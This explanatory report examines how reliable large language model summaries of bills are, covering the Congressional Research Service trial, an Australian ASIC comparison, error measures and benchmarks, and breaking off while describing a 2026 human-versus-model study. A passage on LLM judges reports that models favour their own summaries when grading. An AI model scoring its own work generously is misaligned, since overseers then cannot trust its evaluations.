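# How reliable AI summaries of legislation are, and how policy staff decide when to trust them

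## What a bill summary does and how it can go wrong

A bill summary is a short account of what a bill, or proposed law, would change in existing law. It is written for people who will not read the whole text, including most lawmakers and many policy staff. Policy staff are the personal and committee aides, parliamentary researchers and agency analysts who read legislation and brief others on it. Lawmakers and staff use summaries to decide which bills deserve a closer look, what to advise and sometimes how to vote. Specialists used to write nearly all of these summaries. Staff can now also get one in seconds from a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Whether they can rely on it depends on how often LLM summaries misstate a bill or leave out something important, and how likely readers are to notice.

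### Who writes summaries, and why many bills have none

Legislative analysts at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), a nonpartisan agency within the Library of Congress, write the summaries of bills in the US Congress, according to *Congress.gov*'s help page *About Legislation of the U.S. Congress*. Each summary appears with the bill's text on that site, the official source for federal legislation, and the summaries go back to 1973, according to a guide for congressional staff from the Congressional Research Service (2026). CRS takes no position on whether a bill should pass, so both parties can use the same summary.

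Bill summaries have a much wider audience than Congress. Congress.gov had more than 82 million visits in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Data Coalition's *Congressional Data Task Force Recap* (2026), though not all of them were by people. When AI bots overloaded the site on June 16, 2026, the Library of Congress began asking visitors to verify that they were human, and traffic fell by 98%, according to First Branch Forecast's *No Longer Scraping By*, a newsletter account of a House hearing. John Rutledge, the Library's deputy chief information officer, told the hearing that 95% of the site's traffic comes from links on other sites, mostly search engines. More than 70% of the site's congressional users also arrive by search. Another witness, Charlotte Lee, was concerned about people who stop at the AI summary above the search results and never reach the site.

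CRS cannot summarize bills as fast as members of Congress introduce them. In March 2024, its interim director, Robert Newlen, told a House panel that CRS had a "huge backlog" of summaries, according to FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries*. The backlog remained in May 2026, when Newlen was acting Librarian of Congress. He told senators that members had introduced more than 14,000 bills since January 2025, more than the 12 people who write summaries could handle, according to FedScoop's *Acting Librarian of Congress seeks funding boost for enterprise AI platform*. A month later, Legis1 (2026), a legislative news service, put the count above 15,000.

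CRS published 5,407 bill summaries in fiscal 2025, according to the Library of Congress' *Fiscal 2027 Budget Justification* (2026). For a team of 12, that is about 450 per person, or nearly two every working day. At that rate, the team would publish about 10,800 summaries in two years, at least 4,000 fewer than the number of bills introduced. The real gap is probably wider, because a bill that changes as it moves through Congress can need a second summary, and fiscal 2025 began three months before the current Congress did.

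The shortage is uneven because CRS works first on bills that are going to the floor for a vote, as its director, Karen Donfried, explained at a June 2026 hearing (Committee on House Administration, *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*). CRS mostly needs help with bills that never get that far, she said at the same hearing, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). Citizen Portal's *CRS seeks $3.5 million to modernize tools and use AI* (2026) puts coverage of floor bills at about 97%, with the summary typically ready some 24 hours ahead. That article is itself an AI-written summary of the hearing and carries a warning that it may contain mistakes, so the figure is unconfirmed. If it is roughly right, the bills without a summary are largely the early and obscure ones, for which an aide is also least likely to find a committee report or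 press coverage.

Instead, the aide may find only the bill's official title. On the *US Congress Legislature* page of LegiScan, a bill-tracking service, the "Summary" column contains only the official title for the newest House bills. One title refers to letting recipients of Indian Health Service scholarships and loans meet their service obligations through half-time clinical practice, "and for other purposes", without listing those purposes.

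Some organisations have begun using AI to summarise bills. Politico announced in January 2024 that subscribers to its Pro service would get AI summaries. The office of Representative Keith Self built its own tool, which summarises introduced bills and recommends floor strategies, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*. CRS would like to use AI too, but its own trial had poor results. Fewer than 3% of 3,000 AI-generated summaries were acceptable, Newlen told Senate appropriators in written testimony. For now, CRS plans to automate single steps in the process, such as identifying which bills are headed for the floor.

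### How a language model summarises a bill

An LLM is an AI system trained on text that writes by predicting what comes next. When an aide pastes in a bill and asks for a summary, software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, then adjusts each list based on the others over many layers of calculation. This is how it can connect "the Secretary" on page 40 to a definition on page 2. The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, repeating this a few hundred times for a 200-word summary.

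The model's word probabilities depend on both the bill and the training data. The training usually helps, since a model that has processed thousands of statutes handles legal phrasing well. But it can also pull a summary towards what similar bills normally contain. If most grant programmes require an annual report to Congress, a sentence about such a report is a likely continuation even if the bill does not require one.

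Length adds a separate difficulty because a model can take in only so much text at once, a limit known as its context window. Most bills fit within current limits. When a bill does not, the software may split it, have the model summarise each part and then have it summarise the summaries. Or it may give the model only the passages that look relevant to the request. Both methods can separate a definition from the clause that depends on it.

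When an aide pastes in only a bill, the model also lacks the text of the law that the bill amends. Some products search for that law, or have the model check its draft against the bill before answering. Without such a step, the model fills in the missing law from its training data, which may contain an outdated version.

### Why bills are hard to summarise

A bill often lacks much of the context a reader needs to understand it, unlike a news article or a research paper. Much legislation consists of instructions for editing existing laws, such as striking "may" and inserting "shall", striking "2027" and inserting "2032", or redesignating paragraph (4) as paragraph (5). These instructions can be nearly meaningless on their own even when they change the law substantially. For example, replacing "may" with "shall" turns a power that an official can leave unused into a duty.

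Professionals have the same trouble, and the House has built software to help. The Comparative Print Suite shows how a bill would change the US Code, the compiled body of federal law. It returns an error when it cannot place a change with confidence, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, citing Politico. Lee, who worked on the suite, told the House hearing that it prompts users to verify the changes it cannot compute. An LLM's summary doesn't flag uncertain changes this way unless someone designs the tool to do so, and a passage that misplaces an amendment reads as smoothly as the rest.

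Definitions and cross-references can make a summary misleading in ways that are harder to notice. A person who works with the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers draft bills for members, gave Politico the example of a bill that defines "state" as only the 50 states. Such a definition can exclude Washington, DC, and tribal nations from a federal programme. A summary with the phrase "grants to states" would match the bill's wording but still mislead an aide who works for a tribal community. The definition may be dozens of pages away, or in another statute that the bill cites.

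A summary can give the right amount but the wrong kind of money. Wade Ballou, who led the Office of Legislative Counsel from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that AI struggles to tell whether a sum should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A $1,000 credit takes $1,000 off a tax bill, while a $1,000 deduction saves someone who pays a 22% rate $220. Ballou was describing AI that drafts bills. Summarising should be easier, because the right term is already in the text, but a summary can still lose the distinction by calling both credits and deductions "tax breaks". A summary can also present authorised spending as money already provided, when a clause that authorises $10 million usually only permits Congress to provide it later.

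A summary can also go wrong by leaving out exceptions and dates. An "except that" clause can exempt the largest group a rule would otherwise cover. "Notwithstanding any other provision of law" can override statutes that the bill never names. An effective date three years away, or an expiry date two years after that, may determine whether a programme matters to anyone now in office. A writer trying to be brief will be tempted to cut these phrases because they are short, come late in a section and sound like boilerplate.

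### One clause, three summaries

Suppose that section 12(b) of an invented law, the Rural Clinics Act, reads:

> The Secretary may award a grant of $50,000 to each eligible clinic.

A new bill contains this clause:

> Section 12(b) of the Rural Clinics Act is amended by striking "may" and inserting "shall". This amendment takes effect on October 1, 2028, and does not apply to a clinic operated by a hospital.

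A correct summary would be: "Starting October 1, 2028, the Secretary would have to award a $50,000 grant to each eligible clinic. These grants are optional under current law and would remain optional for hospital-operated clinics."

This summary contains a hallucination: "From October 1, 2028, the Secretary would have to award a $50,000 grant to each eligible clinic. Clinics that hospitals operate could no longer receive grants." The second sentence is wrong. Under the bill, the Secretary does not have to award grants to hospital-operated clinics, but they can still receive them. The mistake is easy to make because the clause does treat these clinics differently, and clauses that do so usually exclude them.

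A summary can also be true but incomplete: "The bill would require the Secretary to award $50,000 grants to clinics under the Rural Clinics Act." The Secretary would owe a grant to every eligible clinic that a hospital does not operate, but the summary leaves out the starting date and the exception for hospital clinics. An aide whose district has one clinic, run by the local hospital, could read this summary and tell the member that the grant is guaranteed.

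A hallucination is a statement in a summary that the source text contradicts or does not support. An omission is a provision, condition, exception or amount that the reader needed but the summary leaves out. Faithfulness is how fully the source supports what the summary says. The summary that drops the date and the hospital exception is completely faithful, so faithfulness alone is a poor guide to whether a summary is safe to use.

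The $50,000 figure appears nowhere in the bill, so a checker who compared the correct summary with the bill alone would mark the amount as unsupported. When a bill amends an existing law, the source used to check the summary has to include that law as well.

Researchers define some of these categories differently. Cossio's *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the text given to the model, from extrinsic ones, which conflict with the model's training data or with reality. It also distinguishes faithfulness to the input from factuality, meaning truth about the world. If a summary of the clinic bill added the correct number of rural clinics in the country, the addition would be factual but not faithful. Cossio's intrinsic category includes some omissions of crucial details. In bill summaries, these omissions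 are better counted separately, because a reader has to look for them in a different way.

Cossio also relays a proof that no LLM can be free of hallucination. For any model that a computer can run, the proof constructs a function that assigns one correct output to every input, chosen so that the model gets at least one input wrong at every stage of training. This rules out a model that is right about everything, but it does not give an error rate for bill summaries, because the function need not resemble any task that people care about.

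Many errors are harmless. A material error is a hallucination or omission that could change a reader's advice, vote or public statement. Citizen Portal's AI-written account of the June 2026 hearing places it before a subcommittee, but the Committee on House Administration lists it as a full committee hearing. It is hard to imagine that hallucination changing anyone's decision. The invented ban on grants to hospital clinics is material for any member whose district or state has such a clinic.

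### Measuring the two kinds of error

To count errors, an evaluator breaks the summary into claims, each a single statement that someone can check. The evaluator also lists the source's key facts, the checkable statements that a good summary ought to cover. Two rates follow:

> unsupported-claim rate = unsupported claims / all claims in the summary
>
> omission rate = key facts missing from the summary / key facts in the source

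Suppose a bill has 10 key facts and a summary of it makes 8 claims. One claim has no support in the bill, so the unsupported-claim rate is 1/8, or 12.5%. The other 7 claims are true, but some concern minor points or relate to the same key fact, so the summary covers only 5 of the 10 key facts. The omission rate is therefore 5/10, or 50%. A vendor could advertise this summary as 87.5% accurate even though it leaves out half of the key facts.

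The rates can also change independently. Deleting the unsupported claim lowers the unsupported-claim rate to zero but leaves the omission rate at 50%. Cutting the summary to one correct sentence that covers one key fact leaves no unsupported claims and an omission rate of 90%. A model that writes very little can therefore score very well on unsupported claims.

Neither rate shows how much an error matters, since a wrong section number counts as much as an invented ban. The omission rate also depends on which key facts the evaluator lists, so it is hard to interpret without that list. If a second evaluator split the same bill into 20 key facts and found 8 of them in the same summary, the omission rate would be 60%.

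The most important difference for policy staff is that unsupported claims are easier to check for than omissions. To find unsupported claims, a reader can take each of the 8 claims in the summary and look for the passage in the bill that supports it. This takes longer for longer summaries, but it is manageable even for a long bill if the summary cites sections. To find omissions, the reader has to read the bill or rely on someone who has. Nothing in the one-sentence clinic summary, for example, suggests that the bill contains a hospital exception. Researchers check for omissions by listing the key facts in advance, but an aide who did this for every bill would lose most of the time that the summary saved.

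Staff have to decide how much of a summary to trust. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output without checking it enough. Someone with this bias may act on the system's errors or miss what it does not flag. For example, an aide might copy a wrong date from a summary into a memo, or assume that a bill has no exceptions because the summary lists none.

Calibrated trust means relying on a system according to how accurate it is at the task at hand. For example, an aide might use AI summaries to sort 200 new bills by subject, but read the bill itself before telling a member whom a grant programme leaves out.

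## Trials run by legislatures and public agencies

A few public bodies have tested whether they could rely on AI summaries for their own work. In the test closest to an aide's situation, the Congressional Research Service had its own employees judge AI summaries of real bills, and nearly all of the summaries failed. People in and around Congress disagree about how much of that failure was due to the AI and how much to the test.

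### How CRS tested AI on bills

The Library of Congress was experimenting with AI bill summaries in October 2023, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Flash Report* (2023) on AI in the legislative branch. In January 2024, the Library restricted its staff's use of generative AI to authorised pilots and experiments.

Newlen, then interim director of CRS, told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that CRS was looking at five models for bill summaries. He hoped to put them to use "soon" so that staff could spend more time on analysis. Bloomberg Law reported that CRS was developing the models (*AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress*, 2024). CRS probably wasn't building them from scratch, since it later described testing free versions of popular products.

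Newlen also warned the subcommittee that CRS had checked the accuracy of some of the AI summaries Politico Pro was offering its subscribers, and that these examples "did not pass the test", FedScoop reported. FedScoop did not report how many summaries CRS checked or what was wrong with them. Politico had announced the feature only two months earlier, so the finding applies to an early version. Even so, policy staff were already paying for a product with summaries that CRS would not have published.

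CRS's director, Karen Donfried, described the agency's own trial to the Committee on House Administration on June 25, 2026. CRS had used six LLM products to summarise about 1,000 bills, according to First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match*. Its employees reviewed the resulting 3,000 summaries, and only 3% met CRS's publication standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026) put the share at less than 3%.

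CRS had 3,000 summaries, half as many as it would have had if all six products had summarised all 1,000 bills. At least some products must therefore have summarised only some of the bills. If some products got shorter or simpler bills than others, it would be hard to compare the products fairly.

Pass rates may also have varied widely between products, which the overall figure would not show. Suppose each of the six products wrote 500 summaries and 90 summaries passed in total. Each product might have had 15 passes, a rate of 3%, or one product might have had all 90, a rate of 18%, while the other five had none. An office choosing a tool would want to know each product's pass rate, but the published accounts of the hearing do not give separate results.

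Those accounts, from First Branch Forecast, FedScoop, Legis1 and the committee itself, also leave out the names of the six products, the prompts and how CRS chose the bills. It is unclear how many employees graded each summary, whether they knew AI had written it, and which of the four standards the summaries failed most often. First Branch Forecast complained that it is difficult to evaluate CRS's conclusions about AI without more information about the process.

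The date of the trial is uncertain. FedScoop reported that CRS tested the models over two years. First Branch Forecast described them as products released over the last two years, but added that Donfried's written testimony placed the testing in fiscal 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024). These descriptions don't fit together well, because a trial that ended in September 2024 could hardly have used many products released after June 2024. The fiscal 2024 date is the most credible because it comes from a prepared statement and matches what Newlen told the House in March 2024. If it is right, the results were roughly two years old when Donfried presented them.

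### Why the pass rate is hard to interpret

A summary could describe a bill accurately and still fail because it was hard to follow, gave too much space to minor provisions or used a phrase that sounded partisan. A 3% pass rate therefore does not mean that 97% of the summaries contained a hallucination.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a summary had to meet all four standards, as the reports of the hearing suggest, and that meeting one standard made it no more or less likely to meet the others. If it had a 41% chance of meeting each standard, its chance of meeting all four would be:

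> 0.41 × 0.41 × 0.41 × 0.41 ≈ 0.028, or about 3%

A very different set of products could produce almost the same result. If they met three of the standards 95% of the time and the fourth only 3% of the time, about 2.6% of their summaries would pass. CRS might be able to fix the problem by changing the prompt if the fourth standard were objectivity, but if it were accuracy, the products would be close to useless for this work.

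Failures on the four standards probably overlap. A model that misreads a bill is also likely to emphasise the wrong parts of it, so the same summary would fail on both accuracy and relevance. With enough overlap, the pass rate for each standard could be well below 41% and 3% of summaries would still pass all four. The share of accurate summaries could have been anywhere from about 3% to nearly 100%.

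Even if CRS published the share that met its accuracy standard, that number would not be an unsupported-claim rate, because a single wrong claim may be enough to fail a whole summary. Newlen told House appropriators in March 2026 that CRS could not afford a single hallucination or bad citation, according to Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Suppose that CRS's graders were that strict, that each summary made 20 claims and that each claim had an 84% chance of being correct, regardless of the others. Only about 3% of the summaries would be free of errors:

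> 0.84^20 ≈ 0.03

The other 97% would fail even though most of their claims were true. They would still be poor summaries, averaging about three wrong claims each, but an aide who heard only the pass rate might imagine much worse. A strict standard is hard to meet even for a very good model. If 99% of its claims were correct, about 18% of its 20-claim summaries would still contain an error.

### Whether the result shows that AI is unfit for the task

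Several committee members took the result as a warning about AI in general. Representative Julie Johnson told the hearing that policymakers can't have a "false sense of security" about its accuracy, FedScoop reported. When Representative Laurel Lee asked how AI could help offices answer constituents' questions, Donfried advised them to come to CRS first, citing a lack of confidence in the accuracy of AI analysis, according to excerpts from the Committee on House Administration.

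The size of the failure supports this reading. Chance can't explain it, because a random sample of 1,000 bills would have a margin of error of only about one percentage point. One badly chosen product can't explain it either, since CRS tried six. Harsh grading could explain part of it, but even if half of the rejections were mistaken, nearly half of all the summaries would still have deserved to fail.

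CRS also had good reason to want the trial to succeed, given its backlog. The poor result did later help CRS argue for more money. Donfried asked for $1.6 million a year for better models and five data scientists and AI developers. The Library separately wanted $5.4 million for an AI platform, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). But if the trial took place in fiscal 2024, the grading came well before these requests, so the requests are unlikely to have influenced it.

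Donfried said the task is hard because a bill summary has to cover how the bill would change existing law, as well as what the bill does. This is a real difficulty, but the way CRS set up the test may have contributed to it. If CRS gave the products only the text of each bill, a tool that looks up the current law first would avoid some of the errors. It isn't clear from the accounts of the hearing whether CRS gave them anything more.

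The main reason not to read too much into the result is the age and type of the products. CRS used free versions of popular platforms, and First Branch Forecast wondered whether more modern ones would do better. Donfried seemed open to that possibility too. When Representative Stephanie Bice asked about building a custom model, Donfried answered that if the Library got its platform and could train an LLM on legislative data, CRS would be set up to produce bill summaries with it. That answer does not fit well with the view that AI is inherently unsuited to the job.

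CRS's house style may also have caused some of the failures. CRS has been writing summaries for more than 50 years and likely has firm conventions for content, order and wording. A general-purpose chatbot would break many of these unless someone explained them in the prompt. A CRS editor would have to correct such a summary before publishing it, but an aide who wanted to know what the bill did might not notice anything wrong.

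Others object that the standard is too strict. Aubrey Wilson works for the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff to use AI. In testimony submitted to House appropriators three months before the hearing, Wilson argued that no AI system can meet a standard of "100 percent accuracy or nothing". Wilson thinks an agency that insists on it will buy expensive tools and leave them unused. First Branch Forecast made a similar argument about CRS wanting certainty from its tools in general, warning that people who can't get information from official sources will look elsewhere.

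This argument is strongest for the early and obscure bills in CRS's backlog. Without an official summary of these bills, staff often have either no summary at all or an unchecked one that an aide got from a chatbot. An official summary with a few mistakes could be better than either.

An error in a summary that CRS publishes on Congress.gov could do more damage than one in a chatbot's answer to a single aide. It would reach both parties, the press and the public, and readers would be less likely to check it because they have good reason to trust CRS. CRS can reasonably require what it publishes to be nearly perfect, while an aide deciding which of 200 bills to read first can accept a much lower standard. The trial tested summaries against CRS's standard, and many that failed might have been good enough for the aide.

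The age of the products is the more serious limitation, because it matters however strictly CRS graded. The trial is good evidence that Congress could not have handed its summaries over to free chatbots in 2024, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often a current model's summary would mislead an aide. It also gives no reason to assume that current models would pass, since CRS has yet to report a test of them.

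### How AI compared with people in an Australian trial

The CRS trial's pass rate would be easier to judge alongside the rate for human-written summaries, but accounts of the trial don't mention employees grading any. Analysts' first drafts might also often fall short of CRS's publication standards.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, compared AI with its own staff. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, ran the trial for ASIC over five weeks in January and February 2024, according to the Australian technology news site Information Age (2024). Language Log's blog post *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, which reproduces a report from the news outlet Crikey, describes the method more fully.

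AWS tried several models and chose the most promising, Meta's Llama2-70B. It had the model summarise five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. The prompt asked for mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, with page references and context. Ten ASIC employees of varying seniority did the same task with similar instructions. Five ASIC assessors then scored the summaries without knowing that AI had written some of them. They judged each summary's coherence and length, and how well it identified the three kinds of content requested.

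The human summaries scored 61 out of 75 points (81%), and the AI summaries scored 35 (47%). The human summaries did better on every criterion and every submission, but still lost almost a fifth of the points. If ASIC had set a strict pass mark that counted only perfect summaries, many of the human ones would presumably have failed too.

The gap was especially large for finding references to ASIC documents in a long submission, which AWS called a "notoriously hard task" for this type of AI. This part of the trial is also the most relevant to bills, because an aide who wants to know how a bill affects hospitals has to find every clause that mentions them.

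The assessors also found incorrect information, missed points and irrelevant material in the AI summaries. ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, had told senators in May 2024 that the AI's work "wasn't misleading, but it was bland". But AWS's draft report, which became public later, recorded misleading information in some of the summaries. Parliament got the written findings only because Senator David Shoebridge asked for them. The discrepancy between Longo's testimony and the draft report is a reason for caution about the CRS trial, which the public knows mainly through officials' testimony and news reports.

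The ASIC trial was much smaller than CRS's, with only five documents, so one unusually difficult submission could have shifted the scores considerably. The blinding was also imperfect, since three of the five assessors later said they had suspected AI was involved, which may have affected their marks. Testers spent only one week improving the model and its prompts, and ASIC thought this had probably limited the model's performance. AWS noted that other promising models came out during the trial and that the results might not apply to them.

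Nearly three years later, the 47% score is mostly of historical interest. It would also be an imperfect guide to how well AI summarises bills. A submission to an inquiry argues for something in ordinary prose, and a reader can usually follow it without looking up another document. Many bills require readers to consult other documents, but a bill's numbered sections and defined terms make a summary easier to check.

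### When checking a summary takes longer than writing one

ASIC's assessors generally agreed that the AI summaries could create more work, because someone would have to check them and the original documents sometimes presented the information better. Whether AI drafts save time depends on how long they take to review, how often they pass, and how much work it takes to fix those that fail.

CRS's output in fiscal 2025 works out at about four hours of one person's time per summary. Suppose that an analyst could review an AI draft in one hour and had to start again from scratch whenever it failed. With a 3% pass rate, the average time per summary would be:

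> 1 hour + (0.97 × 4 hours) ≈ 4.9 hours

The analyst would be better off without the AI. Under these assumptions, using it would save time only if more than a quarter of the drafts passed.

If the analyst could repair a failed draft in two hours, the average would fall to about 2.9 hours, saving more than an hour per summary, even with the same 3% pass rate. The review and repair times are invented, but they show that a low pass rate alone doesn't prove that AI drafts waste time. CRS would also need to know how long its analysts took to fix the drafts. Its decision to automate smaller steps instead would make sense if repairs were slow, but the accounts of the hearing don't include repair times.

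Checking the summaries also costs far more than generating them. At the hearing where Donfried reported the trial, Chairman Bryan Steil praised the bill-summary tool from Representative Keith Self's office. According to Steil's opening statement, published by the Committee on House Administration, the tool also drafts regulatory impact statements and costs less than a dollar per analysis. At that price, analyzing 15,000 bills would cost less than $15,000, but reviewing each result for an hour would take one person about seven years of full-time work.

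Steil called the tool "early proof" that AI can help members with oversight and legislative analysis. The statement includes the tool's price but no measure of its accuracy. The tool may well be better than the products that CRS tested, since it is newer and its makers designed it for bills. But without a count of its errors, another office would have to test it before relying on it.

### Trials on public comments

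Researchers at Victoria University of Wellington worked with three New Zealand ministries, covering business, education and primary industries, to test three LLMs on responses to public consultations. The models summarised and analysed the responses, according to the university's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

Summarising consultation responses is a different task from summarising a bill, so a model's score on one is weak evidence of how well it does the other. A consultation can bring in many responses, and officials want to know which views are common and what reasons people give. Misreading one response in a thousand hardly changes the overall picture, whereas misreading one clause in a bill can lead a summary to describe an optional grant as guaranteed. Omissions can still matter in consultations, because a summary of common themes could easily leave out a technical flaw that only one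 response pointed out.

CRS is more willing to use AI for this kind of work. First Branch Forecast reported that CRS is using AI to sort comments on proposed federal regulations into supportive, neutral and opposed. The Sunlight Foundation piloted a similar tool, DocketWrench, in 2012. An analyst can check the sorting by reading a sample of the comments, which is usually much quicker than checking a summary of a long bill against the laws it amends.

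The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had late-stage prototypes for two tasks by March 2024, according to FedScoop. One organised comments on regulations, and the other summarised GAO's legislative mandates, the provisions of law that direct it to do particular work. The second task is closer to summarising bills but narrower, because GAO's staff know what kind of provision they are looking for and can compare each summary with a specific passage.

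### What CRS could learn from its next test

CRS and the Library's information technology office planned to test five more tools in fiscal 2027: ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot. Legis1 described this as a 12-month evaluation. Since fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026, it would end in late September 2027 at the earliest. By then, the first versions tested could be a year old. Reports of the plan also do not make clear whether the tasks will include bill summaries.

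The quickest way to measure how much AI has improved would be to repeat the earlier trial. CRS already has about 1,000 bills and 3,000 graded summaries. If it ran current products on the same bills and graded the results in the same way, it could attribute most of any change in the pass rate to the products. However, CRS may have published its own summaries of some of those bills since the first trial. Those summaries could be in a newer model's training data, which would inflate its score. CRS could check for this by adding some newly introduced bills.

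CRS could also mix in summaries by its own analysts without telling the graders which were which, as ASIC did. That would show how often human drafts fail and whether graders judge AI summaries more harshly. Bills headed for a floor vote would suit this, because analysts have to summarise them anyway.

Other agencies could run similar comparisons at modest cost. Wilson proposed a $650,000 fund for eight agencies that support Congress, including $100,000 for CRS. Each agency would compare at least two platforms, and the staff who do the work, rather than technical specialists, would lead the testing. The main strength of an in-house trial is that the people judging the output know the documents and will have to deal with the tool's mistakes. An outside researcher can count unsupported claims but may not know which exception every affected member will ask about.

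The people running an in-house trial can also withhold the details, which leaves aides elsewhere with little more than a percentage. Introduced bills are public, so CRS has little need to keep the summaries that failed confidential. If it published them with the graders' reasons, aides could see how many would have led to bad advice and how many only needed editing.

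## Benchmarks that compare AI and human summaries of laws

Nobody outside CRS can rerun its trial, because the summaries and grades are not public. Benchmarks avoid this problem by providing a shared set of tasks and a fixed scoring method, so any researcher can test a new model and compare the result with earlier ones. Benchmarks for legislation use bills or laws that already have an official summary. Researchers compare the AI's summary with this official one, called the reference summary.

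The results of two large tests from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, human raters preferred human-written summaries to those of five leading models. In the other, most models scored between 85 and 90 out of 100 on a group of legal tasks that includes summarising US bills. Much of the difference comes from what the scores measure and whether a person or a model assigned them.

### Two collections of official summaries

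*BillSum* (Kornilova and Eidelman, 2019) contains 22,218 bills from the US Congress and 1,237 from California, with their official summaries. The Congressional Research Service wrote the federal summaries, and California's Legislative Counsel wrote the state ones. The federal bills date from 1993 to 2018, and 3,269 of them form the test set.

BillSum includes only bills between 5,000 and 20,000 characters long, about 20% of the federal bills from the years it covers. Kornilova and Eidelman excluded shorter bills because CRS summaries of them often repeat most of the text, and very long ones because summarising several large sections is more like summarising several documents at once. The remaining bills average about 1,400 words, so BillSum doesn't measure how well a model summarises a spending bill of several hundred pages.

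It does include bills that amend existing law, such as one that inserts a phrase into the Endangered Species Act about getting "the consent of the Governor" of each state where a species is present. California's summaries make such changes easier to follow by describing existing law first. One explains that a bicycle ridden in the dark must have a red rear reflector, then that the bill would also allow a red light with a built-in reflector.

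*EUR-Lex-Sum* (Aumiller, Chouhan and Gertz, 2022) pairs EU laws with the official summaries on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal website, in all 24 official languages. The dataset, which later papers often call EurLexSum, has between 391 (Irish) and 1,505 (French) pairs per language. Its test set has 188 laws, all available in every language. Another dataset with almost the same name has 4,595 documents in a single language, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025).

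EurLexSum is less varied than its size suggests. The EU's Publications Office told Aumiller and colleagues that translators work from the English version of both the laws and the summaries. Testing a model in 24 languages therefore shows how well it handles different languages, but does not test it on more laws.

A more serious flaw is that 20–30% of the official summaries cover several laws, but the dataset pairs each summary with only the longest law. If a summary makes a true statement about one of the other laws, the grader doesn't have the text of that law and would probably mark the statement as unsupported.

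### Why shared words are a poor test of legal accuracy

For years, researchers mostly scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much of a summary's wording also appears in the reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. The usual version of ROUGE-1 is:

> ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the summary + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference summary of a clinic bill is "The Secretary would have to award a grant to each eligible clinic", which has 12 words. An AI summary reads "The Secretary would not have to award a grant to each eligible clinic". This reverses the meaning, but it has 13 words and shares 12 of them with the reference, so it scores 24/25, or 0.96. Another summary correctly reads "Every clinic that qualifies would get a grant", but it has 8 words and shares only 4, so it scores 8/20, or 0.40.

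Counting pairs of words makes this worse. The wrong summary gets a ROUGE-2 score of 0.87, and the correct one gets 0.11.

ROUGE scores are also hard to interpret on their own. In the original BillSum tests, the best system extracted whole sentences from each bill and scored 40.8 out of 100 on ROUGE-1. Kornilova and Eidelman also built an "oracle" that selected sentences using the reference summary, which a real system would not have, and it scored only 45.1. Even a very good summary could therefore score well below 100, and a score of 40 does not mean that a summary is 40% accurate.

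Some newer measures compare meaning instead of wording. They convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate how similar the two lists are. These measures may not work much better for legislation. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) compared several measures on AI-written texts about Romanian bills. Embedding similarity had essentially no correlation with the quality scores that a language model gave the same texts (−0.04, where 1 is a perfect correlation). ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, had a correlation of 0.42.

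Automatic scores can also differ from human judgments. *Summarizing Long Regulatory Documents with a Multi-Step Pipeline* (Sie, Beek and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of older systems in which human evaluators favoured models trained on legal text, while automatic measures ranked general-purpose models higher. An office that relied on the automatic measures could have chosen the wrong tool.

### How language models grade summaries

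An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's output. A researcher gives it the summary, a set of criteria, and the source or reference summary (or both) to check against. The judge scores the summary on each criterion. It can grade thousands of summaries cheaply, and it is much more likely than ROUGE to detect that an extra "not" reverses a sentence.

LLM judges can be biased by the order in which summaries appear, and they tend to favour their own writing. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, measured this second bias by having five models grade one another's summaries on a five-point scale. When Claude Opus 4.6's grades of its own summaries were excluded, human summaries scored 0.49 points higher than Claude's on faithfulness. When those grades were included, the gap fell to 0.26, even though Claude was only one of five judges.

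Leaving out a model's own vote is an easy fix for that bias, but it doesn't help if all the judges share a preference. They may, for example, all prefer longer texts. In the Romanian study, the judge gave longer texts higher scores, with a correlation of 0.56. Some of those texts may have deserved their higher scores, since they had room for more of the relevant arguments. The judge also scored generously, never giving less than 3 out of 5, and it gave one model exactly 4 for its coverage of arguments in 97% of cases.

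Liu and colleagues also checked their judges against people. Asked which of two summaries was more faithful, the judges chose the same one as most human raters in 73–83% of cases, depending on the judge. Guessing would give about 50%. This level of agreement is good enough to compare models over thousands of documents, because many of the mistakes will even out, but not to tell an aide whether a particular summary is safe to use.

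### Human summaries against five models from 2026

In the main test by Liu and colleagues, people compared human-written summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, using five datasets. EurLexSum supplied the laws, and the other four contain Chinese novels, science papers, news articles and recorded research talks.

For each document, three raters saw the source and six summaries in random order, without knowing who or what had written them. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

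- informativeness, or how much of the key information it covers
- faithfulness, or whether its claims are accurate
- coherence, or how well it reads
- conciseness, or whether it avoids repetition and padding.

They then ranked all six summaries from worst to best.

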